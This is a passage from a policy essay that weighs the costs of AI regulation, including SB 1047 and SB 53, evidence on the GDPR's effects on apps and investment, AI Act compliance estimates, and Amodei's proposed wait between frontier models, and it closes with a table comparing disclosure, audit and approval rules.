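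However, it is more useful to judge a rule by whom it would keep out of the market than by the motives behind it. In 2024, critics accused technology giants of drafting SB 1047, although Meta, OpenAI and TechNet all opposed it. A reporting duty that starts at $500 million in revenue would keep out almost nobody, whereas a licence requirement for releasing models could keep out many, especially if the authority treated the leading companies' own practices as the standard.

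### Rules written before the evidence

Legislators may also regulate the wrong models. The committee that amended SB 1047 admitted that models above the bill's threshold might "end up being completely harmless", and that a model a tenth as large might one day be dangerous. It also quoted the Center for a New American Security's counterargument that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

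The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for a law that requires models to pass a test, because someone has to choose the test and the passing score. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI proposed that June. It found that OpenAI described the legal structure, especially the part that would override state laws, in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the framework depended on. Policymakers would have to develop much of that themselves.

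A reporting law needs less of this. It can also supply evidence for later rules, as NHTSA's crash reports supplied evidence for its investigations of self-driving cars. But legislators can still ask for the wrong information, as they did when SB 53's definition of an incident excluded the most important incident of the law's first year.

### Trade secrets and security details

A mandatory report may reveal how a company trains its models, or reveal to attackers how its safeguards work. SB 1047 would have let developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public from the protocols and audit reports they published. The attorney general could have requested the full versions, which would have been exempt from public records requests.

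This would reduce the risk without eliminating it. The state would hold full copies from every leading developer in one place, which would make its files a tempting target for spies. Using an auditor also means more people know the secrets. But the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the withheld material, as with METR's report on Anthropic.

### What the GDPR did to apps

Economists have studied the costs of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to ask people's permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let people see, correct and erase their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

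*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps then fell by 47.2%. About 200,000 new apps had appeared each quarter in 2016 and 2017, so a fall of that size would mean roughly 94,000 fewer per quarter.

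The missing new apps matter because developers can't reliably predict which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that the law discouraged apps people wanted as well as ones they didn't. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

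The estimate that a third of apps left because of the GDPR is probably too high. Around the same time, Google began removing outdated, low-quality and non-compliant apps on a scale not seen before in its store's ten years. Apple had always removed such apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, little more than in the period before. Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies but concluded that these came too early or too late to explain the sudden drop. They also had no clean comparison group, because the GDPR applies to developers anywhere who process the data of people in the EU.

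The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to the purge, which removed existing ones, although stricter screening by Google could have kept some new apps out. In an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not cover developers who had left the business, so it may understate the damage.

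### Investment, concentration and what the law was for

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in EU and US technology start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect. European start-ups afterwards raised less money, in fewer deals, relative to American ones. The comparison accounts for global swings in investment, but not for other changes that affected only Europe. Investors may also have moved money from Europe to America, which would widen the gap without an equal loss of investment worldwide.

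Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They found that use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. This supports the claim that broad rules can favour large companies. But both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, and where they lasted longer, it was mainly in advertising.

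None of these studies measures whether Europeans were better off overall. The GDPR was meant to give people control over their data, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that Janßen and colleagues found apps became less intrusive, though part of that improvement continued an earlier trend. Their estimate of consumer surplus counts the apps that people lost but leaves out the benefit of companies collecting less data, so someone who values privacy highly could accept all the estimates and still support the law.

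The GDPR is also only a loose guide to the cost of AI disclosure rules. It restricted how companies made money, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue after it. A duty to report incidents doesn't take away a product or a source of income. The GDPR also applied to tiny app studios, while SB 53 places most of its duties on large companies. The GDPR studies are therefore better evidence of what might happen if an AI law reached small companies than of what SB 53 costs.

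### Direct estimates of compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's price. The Commission had paid for the study behind these figures and wanted the law to pass.

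The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated the cost for a small company at up to €400,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the company must build a quality-management system from nothing. Both estimates predate the final law and concern products such as hiring software, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier developer would pay.

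The American state laws are too new for anyone to have measured their cost over a long period. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI has described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter security while training and testing models. OpenAI has an interest in how regulators see those costs. The costs also come from protecting its models, which a company should do whether or not it has to file a report.

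The closest American figure for the cost of reporting alone is NHTSA's disputed estimate for crash reports, roughly $22,000 a year per company. AI incidents may take much longer to investigate than car crashes, but even a cost 100 times as high would be $2.2 million a year, or 0.44% of $500 million in revenue.

### Amodei's proposed wait

Some proposals would burden developers much more because they would make them wait. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, argues that faster progress means "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined federal legislation that would go further. The legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Government or licensed testers could block a release or even a training run. A company would also have to wait before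 using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can check it.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. That pressure is an argument for a legally required wait, which would hold back every American competitor equally. Häggström objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14 days is far too short. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

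Delay can do serious harm. Amodei moved from biology to AI because he expected AI to speed up medical research, and he still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Suppose a future treatment would save 1,000 lives a month. If a rule delayed it by 90 days, about 3,000 more people would die. Legislatures can easily overlook these deaths because nobody can identify the people involved, whereas the victims of an AI accident would be on the news.

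The harm from a mandatory delay depends on what is delayed. Under Amodei's proposed wait, a hospital or laboratory could use a new model immediately, and only research on the next model would be held up. After four generations, the delay could reach 360 days, but it would probably be shorter because staff and older models would keep working in the meantime. A rule requiring approval before release would also delay the hospital's access to the new model.

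The argument about China is similar. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and several waits could use up all of it. Amodei wants tighter export controls to protect the lead. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September.

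A delay can also improve security. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says this helped it move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The count is Anthropic's own, and many of the issues may have been minor. Still, an attacker needs only one serious flaw, and a stolen model would reduce America's lead more than a six-week delay would.

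### Which objections apply to disclosure

The objections apply with very different force to the three kinds of rule.

| Objection | Duty to disclose | Duty to be audited | Wait or approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Small with a revenue threshold | Moderate: auditors' fees and staff time | Large: an expensive model may sit idle |
| Too little evidence | Weak: reports provide evidence | Moderate: auditors need agreed standards | Strong: a bad test can block a safe model |
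| Harm to open models | Weak | Moderate: nobody can audit every altered copy | Strong: a developer may have to answer for every later change |
| Leaked secrets | Moderate, even with redactions | Moderate: more people see the secrets | Moderate: the authority holds them too |
| Delay to benefits | Very weak | Weak, unless the audit must come before release | Strong |
| Losing ground to China | Weak, apart from leaks | Weak, apart from leaks | Strong |
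| Regulatory capture | Weak with a revenue threshold | Moderate: large companies may shape the standards | Strong: large companies can afford to wait |

A start-up with enough cash for six months would spend half of it waiting 90 days for approval, while a company with billions in revenue could keep selling its older models. Sacks's argument is therefore much more persuasive against approval than against disclosure. Amodei's limit on using new models for research falls between approval and disclosure, because the start-up could still sell its new model.

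Disclosure alone still faces two serious objections. Reports may leak secrets, and redacting them, the usual remedy, makes them less useful to the public. Legislators may also ask for the wrong information and then assume the problem is solved, much as Newsom feared with SB 1047. Letting a regulator update the definitions would help, but companies would then face rules that could change without a vote.

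Fixed costs become serious again if a legislature lowers the revenue threshold or if many states require different reports. A company can easily handle the different deadlines in California and New York, but it would be much harder to comply with a different definition of an incident in every state. That is a good reason for a single federal standard, provided it is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces.
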